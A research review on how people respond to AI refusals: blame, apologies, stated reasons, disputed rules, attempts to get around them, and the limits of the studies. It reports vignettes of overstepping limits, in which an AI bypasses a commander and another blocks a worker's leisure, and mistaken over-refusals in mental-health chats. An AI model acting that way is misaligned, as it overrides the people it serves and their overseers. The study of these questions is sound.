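Participants may simply have found "The developers were not able" evasive. It is an odd thing for a system to display after labelling an image wrongly. The researchers call this kind of blame "pseudo-external", since the developers aren't truly outside the system. A refusal based on a rule is different, because someone else did make the rule. The customer could take "The supermarket has told me not to recommend alcohol" as plain information about who is in charge.

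The developers in the experiment were also anonymous, and participants couldn't complain to them or hold them to account. The customer, by contrast, chose to deal with the supermarket, which has a complaints desk. Attributing the rule to the supermarket may therefore be more useful than attributing it to the company that trained the model, but no study has compared the two.

### When machines admit fault or shift it

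Other experiments also suggest that people like machines to take the blame for their own mistakes. In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?*, Groom, Chen and colleagues (2010) had people teach a robot their personal preferences. The robot did badly, then blamed the participant, the two of them as a team, or itself. People reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them and preferred the one that blamed itself to both others.

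None of these robots blamed an absent third party. Both unpopular versions put at least some of the blame on the participant, so people may have objected to being criticised rather than to the robot shifting responsibility. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against attributing a restriction entirely to someone else. It is more relevant to refusals that call the request wrong. When a chatbot tells an adult that it would be inappropriate to discuss wine, it blames the person who asked, which was the least popular choice in this experiment.

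*AI Apology* (2024), a review of apologies by AI systems, describes a similar pattern across several studies. Systems that accepted responsibility as part of a sincere apology often recovered better than systems that didn't, especially after serious failures. Users reacted badly when systems blamed them or denied the fault.

The review also notes an exception. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, Kim and Song (2021) had 193 people make 40 investment choices in a stock market game, guided by an AI agent whose advice at one point failed them. The agent was either human-like or machine-like, and it apologised by blaming either itself or something external. Self-blame repaired trust better than external blame when the agent was human-like, but the reverse was true when it was machine-like.

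Applying Kim and Song's result to chatbots requires knowing whether people see them as human-like or machine-like. An assistant that chats fluently in the first person is arguably human-like, and in that case the result would favour accepting blame for a failure. The same assistant in a plain search box with a supermarket logo might seem more like a machine. The external cause in a stock market game also needn't be the agent's maker, and blaming circumstances that nobody controls is different from blaming a company that wrote a rule on purpose.

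Self-blame may have worked in these experiments for the reason Walster and colleagues gave, which is that a machine admitting its own mistake is speaking against its interest, while one blaming its developers is protecting itself. If so, the credibility prediction counts against disputing a restriction, because "the rule is too strict, but it isn't mine" makes the assistant look good. The equivalent of self-blame in a refusal would be something like "I've decided not to recommend alcohol here", which would be false if the supermarket had made the decision.

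### An error, a refusal and open defiance

Most research on machines and blame concerns errors, which differ from refusals in ways that could reverse the results. A system that makes an error tries to do what the user wants and fails, while a system that refuses doesn't try. A system is openly defiant when it acts against an instruction from someone entitled to give it. An assistant that disputes the wine rule but follows it is refusing the customer and obeying the supermarket, and it would defy the supermarket only if it named a bottle.

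A chatbot can apologise more fully for an error than for a refusal. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) lists features that the philosopher Nick Smith considers typical of a full apology. The person apologising accepts responsibility, has the standing to do so, no longer endorses the decision, and promises not to repeat it. A chatbot that gets a reservation time wrong can at least promise to correct it, but one that apologises for refusing to recommend a wine can't promise to change, because it will refuse the next customer too. An assistant that disputed the rule could truthfully say that it didn't endorse the decision, but it would lack the standing to accept blame for it.

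In Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment, 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, then chose between pairs of apologies. The apologies were rote (just saying sorry), empathic (focusing on the harm to the user) or explanatory (describing how the mistake came about). People generally preferred explanatory apologies, but they favoured empathic ones after a gender-biased suggestion about careers and had no clear preference after the chatbot invented a citation.

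In one apology for the biased suggestion, the chatbot took responsibility by calling it "my biased assumption" and also traced it to stereotypes in its training data. Most of the blame experiments instead had the machine blame either itself or someone else. A refusal could also combine responsibility with a source, as in "I follow the supermarket's rule on alcohol, so I won't suggest a bottle." But every apology for the biased suggestion came with a successful correction, which would be like telling the customer about the rule and then recommending a wine anyway. The preference for explanations may therefore not apply to refusals.

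In *When Robots Say No* (one of two papers with that title), Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a robot that declined to help. They had 38 people play a firefighting game with the robot as a teammate. Halfway through, the robot didn't come when the player called it. It told half of the players "I'm busy" and the others that it had to help someone leave the building first. It came back to help after 30 seconds.

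Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 during the game:

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Someone needs help leaving the building | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The reason barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered almost completely among players who had heard it. Webb and colleagues suggest that people's emotional reaction to a refusal may be separate from their considered judgement of it. If so, surveys that ask for a rating straight after a refusal could underestimate the value of giving a reason.

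The benefit is less certain than the table suggests. There were only 19 people in each group, and "I'm busy" is ruder as well as less informative. On a longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, scores fell by nearly the same amount in both groups (6.4 and 5.8 points). The robot's reason also differed from an attributed restriction, because the outside demand on its time was one that it apparently agreed with and that most players would approve of.

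Webb and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Bai and Chen that comes closer to testing attribution. A robot departed from a person's directions in a navigation task and then blamed its ability, its integrity or external factors, or gave no explanation. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed external factors and least when it blamed its integrity. This is the opposite of what Khan and Buck found for errors. Perhaps people want a machine to accept blame for its mistakes but prefer to hear that something else made it disregard their wishes. That would reconcile these results with the research on human excuses, but it is only a guess, because there are so few experiments and "external" could mean anything from an obstacle to an employer.

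### Why disobedience is a poor model

People's reactions to machines that disobey can vary widely, and Kuzmenko and Shvai's *When Robots Say No*, the other paper with that title, shows how favourable they can be. The study used robot vignettes and had 54 participants, with an average age of 22. In one of the ten scenarios, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Participants saw one of three responses at random: the robot lifted the crate, refused, citing concern about harm, or refused and offered to fetch a dolly.

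The robots that refused earned far more trust than those that obeyed. They explained their refusals in the first person, as their own judgement, and never cited a rule or a manufacturer. So people can trust a machine that says, in effect, "I won't". But the study did not test a robot that said "I'm not allowed to", or one that refused without giving a reason.

Banks's interviews had the opposite result. She showed participants several invented conversations with an AI, including one about what she calls *subversion*. In it, a person asks an AI to analyse the weather and advise on whether to go ahead with a military operation. The AI does the analysis but sends it to that person's superiors instead. It says that its analysis is better and that "the commander's approval is inconsequential".

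Twenty of the 28 participants judged the AI's subversion to be bad behaviour. Five had mixed feelings, generally because they thought the AI might have been right to put safety first. Participants condemned some much pettier behaviour at least as often. Twenty condemned an AI that seemed to rig a coin toss, and 25 condemned one that gave deliberately illogical advice about writing a paper.

Both machines went against a person in charge, so disobedience alone can't account for the difference. The robot declined to do something dangerous, while the AI took an action that nobody had authorised and boasted about it. Participants in the interviews most often objected that the AI had acted without permission. They also described it as bypassing the chain of command, failing to deliver what the user had asked for and taking control. (The two studies used different questions and very different samples,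 so the comparison is loose.)

An assistant that says it disagrees with the wine rule but follows it takes no unauthorised action and leaves the supermarket in control, so the 20 out of 28 doesn't show that people would dislike a disputed restriction. However, some participants thought the AI was inappropriately human-like or shouldn't assert its superiority, and they might feel the same about a shopping assistant with opinions on company policy.

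Another of Banks's scenarios is more useful for judging attribution, though she didn't design it for that. An AI refuses a worker's request for leisure and blocks everything except work for 48 hours so that the worker meets a deadline. Twenty-one participants called this bad behaviour. The other seven were undecided, mostly because they didn't know whether the worker had asked for the block or a manager had approved it. For these people at least, the source of a restriction affected whether it was acceptable. An AI that named the source would have answered their question, but could have made them like the block more or less.

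The interviews also suggest that people readily blame the humans behind an AI. Participants often attributed bad behaviour to programmers or users, and one said that "the worst parts of ChatGPT are the humans behind it". This seems to conflict with the study in which people attributed more wrongness to the AI but not to its makers. The difference might partly reflect the methods, since interviewees can bring up anyone they like, whereas survey respondents rate the parties that the researcher lists. Customers who already assume that a company wrote the rule would learn little from an attributed restriction beyond which company it was.

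### Does the system mean it?

A chatbot may say it disagrees with a rule without having any attitude to the rule. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots apologise because they echo what humans say, and that they may not be the kind of agent that can apologise at all. The same argument applies to complaints, because people often grumble about rules they have to enforce. A model trained on human writing can produce similar complaints whether or not anything in it corresponds to disagreement. A business could also instruct its assistant to call unpopular rules too strict, to seem to be on the customer's side. If a chatbot publicly criticises its instructions, its words alone can't show which of these happened.

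Whether the system's disagreement is sincere doesn't matter much for a study of users' reactions. Ashktorab and colleagues address the same objection to chatbot apologies. They argue that it is enough if the words would count as an apology from a sincere person and users can easily imagine such a person saying them. Sincerity does matter for honesty, however. If people trusted an assistant more because it seemed to disagree with its rules, but the disagreement was scripted in the system prompt, their added trust would rest on a deception.

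Users' beliefs could change the result too. Someone who thinks chatbots only repeat what companies tell them would take "I think that's too strict" as the supermarket's words and find it baffling. Someone who treats the assistant as a person might feel they had gained an ally. Researchers would need to ask participants what they believe about chatbots' opinions before interpreting an average across both groups.

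### How to test it

An experiment on disputed restrictions would have to separate the claim about who made the rule from the claim about whether the assistant agrees with it. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning customers to one of six replies to the same question about wine:

| | No source named | Supermarket named |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | "I can't recommend alcohol here." | "The supermarket has told me not to recommend alcohol." |
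| Agreement | "I can't recommend alcohol here, and I think that's sensible." | "The supermarket has told me not to recommend alcohol, and I think that's sensible." |
| Disagreement | "I can't recommend alcohol here, though I think that's too strict." | "The supermarket has told me not to recommend alcohol, though I think that's too strict." |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of attribution, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the assistant's opinion. Without the replies that express agreement, a difference between disagreement and no opinion could simply mean that people like or dislike chatbots that have opinions.

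The researchers would need separate questions for each prediction, because an overall satisfaction score would combine several different judgments. Customers could rate how much they blame the assistant, how much they blame the supermarket, how honest the assistant seems, how reasonable the rule is, and how well the assistant's words match its actions.

Disagreeing with the rule also expresses sympathy, since it implies that the customer's request was reasonable. Another group could read a message that sympathises without criticising the rule: "The supermarket has told me not to recommend alcohol. I know that's annoying when you're planning dinner." If customers liked this as much as the disputed version, the assistant could acknowledge their frustration without claiming an opinion about the rule.

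## What do people do after a refusal, and do reasons make them stop?

No study seems to have measured whether people try less often to get refused content from an AI system when it explains why it refused. In interviews, some people say they accept a refusal if the reason makes sense to them, and others say they go elsewhere. The best behavioural evidence on explanations comes from Reddit, where people seem to break fewer rules after moderators explain why they deleted a post, although the explanations were not randomly assigned.

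### Six ways to respond

A customer who has just heard that the shopping assistant can't recommend a wine could do any of the following:

| Response | Example | What the chat log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | Asks how to make gravy | A new question |
| Ask why | "Why can't you recommend wine?" | A question about the refusal |
| Reword in good faith | Explains that the wine is for a family dinner | A second request on the same subject |
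| Deceive the system | Pretends to work for the supermarket | A second request on the same subject |
| Switch | Asks a different assistant | Nothing more |
| Give up | Serves water | Nothing more |

In the log, an honest rewording can look much like a deceptive one, because the supermarket can't easily check what the customer says about themselves.

Rewording, deceiving and switching all count as circumvention attempts, but an honest rewording may be what the system needs to give a helpful answer, as it was for most models in the CarryOnBench test.

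Counting every retry as misuse could therefore give the wrong answer about whether explanations reduce misuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 customers get a bare refusal and 30 try again, 20 honestly and 10 by lying. Another 100 get a reason, and 35 try again, 30 honestly and 5 by lying. Retries rise from 30 to 35, so giving a reason appears to have increased misuse, although it halved the number of lies.

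### What conversation logs show

Kireyev's analysis of chat logs measures whether the user sends another message after the model's first reply, rather than whether they retry the request. Any further message counts as staying, including a complaint, a reworded request, a change of subject or even an empty message. A user who starts a new conversation instead counts as having left.

The analysis covers 15 models and two large collections of real conversations, and uses only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky. It produced 13 reasonably precise estimates, each for one model in one collection. In seven of these, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The biggest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six estimates, including a 0.2-point drop for GPT-4.1 mini, showed no detectable effect.

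GPT-3.5 Turbo users were 8.2 points more likely to send another message after a refusal, but the confidence interval runs from −5.9 to +22.2, so the increase could be due to chance. Kireyev attributes it to users who kept retrying the refused request. If that is right, a business that tracks how many users stay would have mistaken these users for satisfied customers.

Kireyev didn't separate refusals by the reason they gave, and there doesn't seem to be another log analysis that does.

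A company could test whether reasons matter by refusing everyone and randomly varying only the explanation. This would raise fewer ethical problems than testing refusals themselves. Kireyev points out that to compare refusing with answering, a company must deliberately answer risky prompts that its policy would refuse. The supermarket could test explanations for its alcohol rule by changing a line in the system prompt.

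### When writers accept a refusal

Chatbots can also refuse requests for reasons other than safety. *Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explored whether a chatbot that turned down ordinary requests could help creative writers by making them think about how much they rely on AI. Each of the 22 writers brought three requests from their own work in progress, one each for planning, drafting and revising. For example, a writer might ask for a plot outline connecting two existing paragraphs.

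A chatbot built on GPT-4o first fulfilled the requests, then refused each one in six different ways. In every refusal, it said that an AI lacks the human experience the task needs, explained why the request was inappropriate, and suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café for inspiration. The tone ranged from encouraging to openly insulting, and in one version the chatbot asked about the writer's motivation before refusing.

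Qin and colleagues defined acceptance of a refusal as the degree to which writers were willing to reflect on when to use AI, instead of wanting to ignore the refusal or bypass it, for example by using a different AI system.

Writers' acceptance depended largely on whether the reason matched what they already believed. Those who wanted to develop their skills were more receptive to the idea that they should do the work themselves. A writer who had asked for feedback on a story about a real religion decided after the refusal that the AI might have misled them. But writers saw little sense in a refusal to check grammar or look up facts, which they considered technical jobs that software should do.

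Timing mattered too. One writer said they might give up more easily if the chatbot refused at the beginning, when their ideas were least clear. Another said that a refusal would spoil their enjoyment if they already knew what they wanted to write. Some took personal criticism as a challenge, while others disliked the tone so much that they wouldn't have considered the reason.

These interviews support the idea that a good reason makes a refusal more acceptable. In an earlier round with eight writers, one said, "If I'm refused, I need a reasonable reason so that it's more acceptable." But the writers differed on what counted as reasonable, so a developer can't easily write one explanation that suits them all.

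Qin and colleagues' study can't show how much the reasons helped, because every refusal contained them. The writers were also reacting to sample refusals and didn't have to finish any work without the AI. The reasons were unusual too. "You'll grow more as a writer if you do this yourself" appeals to the user's own interests, whereas a safety refusal often protects someone else. Finally, the writers had already watched the chatbot complete each task, so they knew it could help.

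### After a refusal in a conversation about mental health

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals that people took much more personally. They surveyed 53 people in the United States: 32 who used AI systems for mental health support and 21 professionals, such as therapists and psychiatrists. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

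They divide the experience into five phases. The user forms expectations about what the AI will discuss, the AI declines something, the user interprets the wording, the AI refers them elsewhere (often to a doctor or a crisis line), and the user deals with the aftermath.

Three of the six users described what they did in that last phase. One came to accept the refusals and said he felt better once he realised that the system "did it for a reason". Another decided that the system was only trying to be safe, but still felt that nobody could help. The third had been thinking about a prayer when ChatGPT replied that it couldn't break curses for her. She switched to Gemini, which gave her some guidance but didn't go as deep as she wanted. Her switch counts as a circumvention attempt, though it's hard to see what was wrong with it.

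Acceptance could take time. The user who eventually felt better had earlier been angry, and said it was like losing a friend. In the survey, users and professionals read example refusals and rated their effects from 1 ("extremely harmful") to 7 ("extremely helpful"). The ratings averaged 3.49 for effects on the same day and 4.07 for effects over days or longer. These are predictions about other people's conversations, but they suggest that what someone does right after a refusal may be a poor guide to how they see it later.

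Users often read a refusal as a sign of whether they have done something wrong. One user felt ashamed when a chatbot told her that she was bringing up something inappropriate. She preferred the reply from Replika, a companion chatbot, which said it was still learning how to talk about the topic. That wording doesn't blame the user, but if the real obstacle is a rule, it presents a policy as an inability and may encourage the user to try again later, when nothing will have changed.

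The same user preferred open refusals to replies that drifted to a different topic. She said that vague replies can feel gentler to newcomers, but that people who use a chatbot often learn to recognise the stock phrases and struggle to work out what is going on. Partial compliance may therefore not stay popular. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment saw it only once, so they had no chance to learn to recognise it.

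Some refusals were mistakes. One man had mentioned, while talking about ageing, that a single drink now made him tired. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice, which he hadn't asked for. If he had explained what he meant, a log analysis might have counted his correction as a second attempt at a refused request. He also pointed out that "most people who use the model aren't trying to prompt engineer it". Several users wanted the system to ask what they meant before it refused.

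The professionals noticed that AI systems do little to repair the relationship after a refusal. One therapist said that when she has to report a client's suicidal intentions, the client sometimes says they will never tell her anything again. She can work to regain their trust over later sessions, but she doubted that an AI could.

Six interviews can show the range of responses but not how common each one is. Tang and colleagues didn't randomise explanations, and most of their example refusals came from news stories and Reddit posts about bad experiences.

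### Doing it out of spite

Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. It can make people more attached to a choice when someone tells them not to make it. If a supermarket's assistant refuses to answer a question, reactance could lead the customer to repeat it or ask a rival's assistant, partly to show that the supermarket can't stop them.

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured reactance to chatbots that correct people. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine two situations in which they were about to go against good advice, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. Participants told a chatbot their plan, and it replied in one of three randomly assigned styles. The direct chatbot stated what they should and shouldn't do. The polite one suggested an alternative. The third used "verbal leakage", seeming to let a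 criticism slip and then correcting itself.

| Measure | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1–7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1–7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Written answers showing no intention to change | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Written answers saying they would follow the advice | 11% | 33% | 22% |

(For the last two rows, a researcher classified participants' written answers without knowing which chatbot they had used.)

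The polite chatbot provoked the least anger, felt least like a threat to freedom and persuaded the most people. Several people who used the direct chatbot wanted to rebel. One said it "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", while admitting the advice was correct. So a person can agree with the reason for a rule and still resist the rule because of how the system phrased it.

The experiment by Cox and colleagues doesn't show whether reasons reduce reactance, because the randomised message styles differed in both tone and reasons. The direct messages gave only instructions, while some of the polite ones added a reason, such as that taking the bus would cut the person's carbon footprint.

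Advice is also easier to defy than a refusal. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's view of burgers can ignore it and order one, but the customer who was refused a wine recommendation still doesn't have one. Acting on reactance after a refusal takes some effort, so fewer people may do it. But a refusal blocks what the person wanted, which could provoke more reactance than advice does.

Less reactance doesn't necessarily mean fewer retries. Cox and colleagues describe research by Johnson and others on how people refuse a friend's request. Softer words such as "could" and "should" made the refusal seem more polite, but didn't necessarily stop the friend from asking again. A customer might similarly find a gentle refusal less annoying and still try again.

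### Explaining removals on Reddit

Volunteer moderators on Reddit delete posts that break their community's rules and sometimes explain why. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used Reddit's public record to study how people behaved after removals with and without an explanation. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that explanations make people less likely to break the rules again.

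Jhaver and colleagues analysed existing data and didn't randomise the explanations, so their results may overstate the effect of explaining a removal. Moderators may be more willing to give explanations to people who seem to have made an honest mistake, and those people would probably have broken fewer rules afterwards anyway.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. Their study isn't a replication, because it covers only removals where a moderator had left the user a message, so it compares different kinds of message rather than an explanation with no message. The messages weren't randomised either.

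The researchers looked for three outcomes. *Self-censorship* meant that a person's posting fell unusually sharply after the removal. *Resistance* meant that moderators removed an unusually high share of the person's later posts. *Compliance* meant that neither happened.

Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations, such as a badly formatted post, but sometimes with more after serious ones. Emotional messages and appeals to the good of the community seemed more effective for serious violations. The pattern is patchy, since only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and context remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

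If the same were true of AI systems, a detailed reason might help with the supermarket's wine rule but do little good, or even some harm, when someone asks for something dangerous. The analogy is loose, though. Moderators may also write their longest explanations for people who are already arguing with them, which would make long explanations look counterproductive.

People complied more after a message from a bot than after one from a moderator's personal account or the moderating team's shared account. Bots probably handle many of the simple mistakes that are easy to fix, so this may not show that people respond better to automated messages. Self-censorship was most common after messages from team accounts. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the accounts' impersonal, institutional character. An assistant that cites "company policy" could have a similar effect, though nobody has tested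 this.

The definition of compliance is a bigger problem when studying whether people circumvent the rules. If an explanation teaches someone how to disguise a forbidden post, the researchers would count that person as compliant, because they keep posting and avoid removal. Someone who honestly tries to fix a post and gets it wrong again would look more resistant. Zhou and colleagues say Jhaver and colleagues' work leaves it unclear whether people who stay active after an explanation have accepted the rules or found a way around them.

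An experiment would remove the doubt about who receives explanations, because the researchers would assign them, but it would also have to measure behaviour. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on explanations for removing harmful content, but it examined how fair people thought the moderation was, not what they did next.

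### Following a rule that nobody explains

People often follow rules that come with no explanation. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 977 people in the United States saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second until they pressed a button, and they kept whatever was left. A rule told them to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds. Following the rule cost them $1.20, and there was no penalty or harm to anyone if they broke it.

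Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and half read that another person on Prolific had. The rule had no stated purpose. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% in the other group. Suri and colleagues calculate that any real difference in compliance is probably smaller than 6.7 percentage points. Compliance was similar even though participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow participant (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale).

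The researchers randomised the source of the rule, not whether it came with a reason, so the experiment can't show what effect a reason would have had. It does show that many people will give up money to follow a pointless rule. If people responded to refusals in the same way, a reason could only change the behaviour of those who wouldn't have stopped without one.

But the coin rule applied to the participants themselves, whereas the rule behind a refusal, like the supermarket's, applies to the assistant. A customer who asks about wine again isn't breaking any rule and may not see asking as disobedience. People in a paid study may also feel obliged to follow anything on the screen that is labeled a rule.

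### Do reasons persuade people or give them something to argue with?

A reason could reduce circumvention attempts by making the rule acceptable. It could also increase them by giving people something specific to argue against, which a bare refusal doesn't do. For example, if the assistant says that some of its users are under the drinking age, a customer can reply, "I'm 45."

Some evidence from AI refusals supports the first hypothesis, but all of it is about attitudes. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, explained refusals frustrated participants less. Some of the writers were willing to rethink their request, and one mental health user accepted refusals once he saw a purpose in them. None of this shows that people stopped trying, and research on refusing friends' requests suggests that someone can be less frustrated and still ask again.

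Evidence from AI refusals supports the second hypothesis even less. CarryOnBench shows that models often help more when a user explains a harmless purpose, but not that people are more likely to explain when they know why the model refused. The mental health user who preferred open refusals did say that they showed her that something she had written was "tripping the system". On Reddit, long explanations after serious violations had worse results, which fits this hypothesis but could have other causes.

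Neither hypothesis has behavioural evidence from AI refusals, and both could be true. Reasons might satisfy people who had no strong wish for the content and help determined people to try again. In Zheng and colleagues' role-play, participants with benign motives were, if anything, more dissatisfied with refusals than other participants, so we can't assume that determined people are mostly malicious. An experiment to test these hypotheses would need a large sample if few people retry.

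Arguing with a reason can be legitimate. If the alcohol rule exists to protect children, an adult who gives their age has raised a relevant fact, and the assistant should help if it can confirm their age. But a 15-year-old can also type "I'm 45." A reason that depends on facts about the user encourages people to make claims the system can't check. The assistant could instead say, "I can't verify anyone's age here, so I give everyone the same answer." That still explains the rule, but customers can't rebut it by stating their age. This suggests that the content of the reason could matter more for circumvention than whether the assistant gives one.

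A disputed restriction might encourage people to try again, but the evidence for this is very indirect. Suri and colleagues also asked participants whether they would follow the coin rule if various shares of other people disapproved of breaking it. With ChatGPT as the rule-setter, 44% said they would follow it if at most a fifth of people disapproved, and 74% if more than four-fifths did. An assistant that calls its own rule too strict suggests that it wouldn't disapprove of breaking it. If users respond to the assistant's view as participants said they would to other people's, the criticism would lead more of them to try to get round the restriction. It would also give them an argument to use, such as that the rule is too strict "for a question about dinner".

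## What can these studies not show?

These studies can't show whether people behave differently after a refusal if the system gives a reason, names the rule's author or disputes the rule. Most asked people to rate replies that researchers had prepared, often to questions the participants had no reason of their own to ask. An experiment could answer much of this question, but it would need thousands of participants.

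### Rating a reply to someone else's question

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment didn't need the answers to the ready-made requests they read, so they lost nothing when the AI refused. They also couldn't write back to argue, explain themselves or try again.

People can have far more at stake when an assistant refuses their own request. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed about mental health conversations said that refusals made them feel insulted or under surveillance. A chatbot's refusal to tell a fictional person about balanced diets is unlikely to provoke either reaction.

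We don't know which way this biases the results. Careful wording might matter more to someone who has just typed something private, or less to someone who really needs an answer and cares mainly about getting one.

### Lower trust without less reliance

Researchers often use trust questionnaires because they are much easier to collect than records of behavior. But the two measures can give different results, as they did in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), which tested an interface that helps people check AI-written answers. The PaperTrail interface splits an answer into separate claims, flags those that the source documents don't seem to support, and lists relevant points that the answer left out.

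In the experiment, 26 people in research jobs at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars missions. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, a standard interface that linked sentences in the AI's answers to passages in the sources. The researchers measured stated trust in the AI with a questionnaire, and reliance by how much of the AI's draft remained after editing, with 1 meaning no substantive changes.

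| | Standard interface | PaperTrail | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |

Stated trust fell significantly, but people kept about as much of the AI's text as before. Someone who had seen only the questionnaire results would probably have expected people to edit more.

Participants' comments suggest that time pressure was a reason. More than half mentioned the limit of around 20 minutes per draft, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Similarly, a customer who trusts the shopping assistant less after a refusal may keep using it because they have guests arriving in an hour.

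The experiment was too small to show that reliance stayed the same. Judging by the spread of scores, the change in reliance has a margin of error of roughly 0.10 to 0.15, so reliance could have fallen by about 0.1. Relative to the spread of scores, that would be about as large as the fall in trust.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 participants for reasons such as typing gibberish or rushing through without using the interface. They did this without looking at the trust and reliance scores, but people who rush may be the ones who rely on AI most. The reliance measure is also ambiguous, because a participant who left the draft unchanged may have accepted it blindly or trusted PaperTrail to flag anything that needed fixing.

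Other research on whether trust predicts reliance is mixed. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which used interviews and think-aloud sessions, students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. But *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use AI, describes a three-question trust scale that predicted people's intention to rely on a system. So trust scores have some value, although people's reported intentions may not match their behavior. The review recommends measuring trust and reliance separately.

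### Pretending to have a motive

Zheng and colleagues assigned participants a reason for asking each question, but acknowledge that they couldn't check whether people stayed in the role. Even someone who plays a role conscientiously doesn't face the risks of really being in that situation. In an experiment on online banking, people who played a role behaved significantly less securely than people who used their own passwords, perhaps because the role-players had no money of their own to lose.

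Using real accounts may not solve the problem either. *Commentary on new usable security research* argues that the banking experiment didn't account for how taking part in research affects people, and so overestimated how often they disregard security indicators in real life. Participants may assume, for example, that the researchers wouldn't let anything bad happen to them.

Studies that ask participants to role-play people with bad intentions could make such people look either more or less persistent than they are. A participant pretending to be an arsonist doesn't benefit from an answer about lighting fires and risks nothing by asking. A real arsonist would want the answer more, but might also worry that the company keeps a record of the conversation. Chat logs contain requests with real motives, but researchers who read the logs can only guess what those motives were.

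### Is it the reason or the length?

Explained refusals are usually longer than bare ones, so people may have liked either the reason or a reply that looked less curt. Nahar and colleagues' bare refusal has six words, and the versions with a reason have 11 or 13. Longer policy refusals won more often in the Chatbot Arena votes, which is some reason to suspect that people liked the less curt reply.

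Length probably doesn't fully explain why explained refusals raised satisfaction. Nahar and colleagues' explained refusals raised it much less among participants who saw four of them than among those who saw two, though the refusals were equally long in both groups. If people simply preferred longer replies, the two gains should have been similar. Length could still account for part of the larger gain. The researchers could have measured how much by padding the bare refusal with words that gave no reason.

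### Who takes part in online studies?

The two main experiments on explained refusals used only Prolific participants in the United States. In Nahar and colleagues' sample, 64% had at least a bachelor's degree and 73% used AI tools at least a few times a week. All were adults fluent in English. The results may not apply to children, to people who rarely use AI, or to other languages and cultures.

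Culture could affect users' responses a good deal. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested a different feature, how human the AI seems, and found that its effects on engagement and trust varied around the world. Similarly, a refusal that sounds frank to Americans might sound rude elsewhere.

Participant screening is a particular problem for studies of circumvention. Zheng and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 100 earlier Prolific studies and had a 99% approval rate. This is a sensible way to avoid careless answers, but it selects people who are used to following instructions and who may be less willing than most to lie to a chatbot.

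Studies of chat logs don't rely on survey panels, but their results still depend on whose conversations the logs contain. Kireyev estimated the effect of GPT-4o's refusals in two samples of conversations from the same source. A refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 2.9 percentage points in the sample chosen for its risky prompts, and by more in the general sample. Kireyev concludes that businesses need to measure the effect on their own users instead of relying on a figure for the model.

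### Refusals have changed since

The refusals that researchers compared were also simpler than those that many recent models write. A bare refusal was only a "no", and an explained one added only a reason. Li and colleagues found that refusals in 2026 often combine a moral judgement with an offer of other help, and sometimes with a safer alternative. Comparing bare and explained refusals doesn't help a developer whose model already gives a reason decide which of these other parts to keep.

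The experiments on wording all used refusals written as sentences, so they don't show how people react to an error message. In 2% of Li and colleagues' tests, a safety filter blocked the request and returned only an error. A user could easily mistake this for a crash and send the same request again without meaning to get round a rule.

### Should people like a good safeguard?

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction wouldn't show whether a safeguard works. Someone who asks how to get into a neighbour's email account will dislike any effective refusal. Nahar and colleagues, writing about false answers, similarly argue that dissatisfaction alone doesn't justify relaxing a refusal policy, and that legal, medical and security systems may need to accept some dissatisfaction.

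Average ratings also hide the few people who pose most of the risk. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to reset the password on someone else's email account. Of these, 990 are helping a relative and 10 want to break in. If all 10 changed their rating from 1 to 7, the average would rise by only 0.06 points (10 × 6 ÷ 1,000). A new refusal that pleased the 990 but showed the 10 how to rephrase their request would look like a clear improvement in the average rating.

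People can also be satisfied with a reply that fails them. *MonitrLLM* (2026) combined chat transcripts with users' notes on how things turned out. One person rated a conversation 4 out of 5 after 16 follow-up exchanges, but noted that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Neither the rating nor the transcript showed this.

Satisfaction is still worth measuring because it reflects part of a restriction's downside. For the wine rule, annoyed customers may be most of the downside. To judge whether the restriction is worth having, a developer would also need to know how much harm it prevents and how many legitimate requests it blocks.

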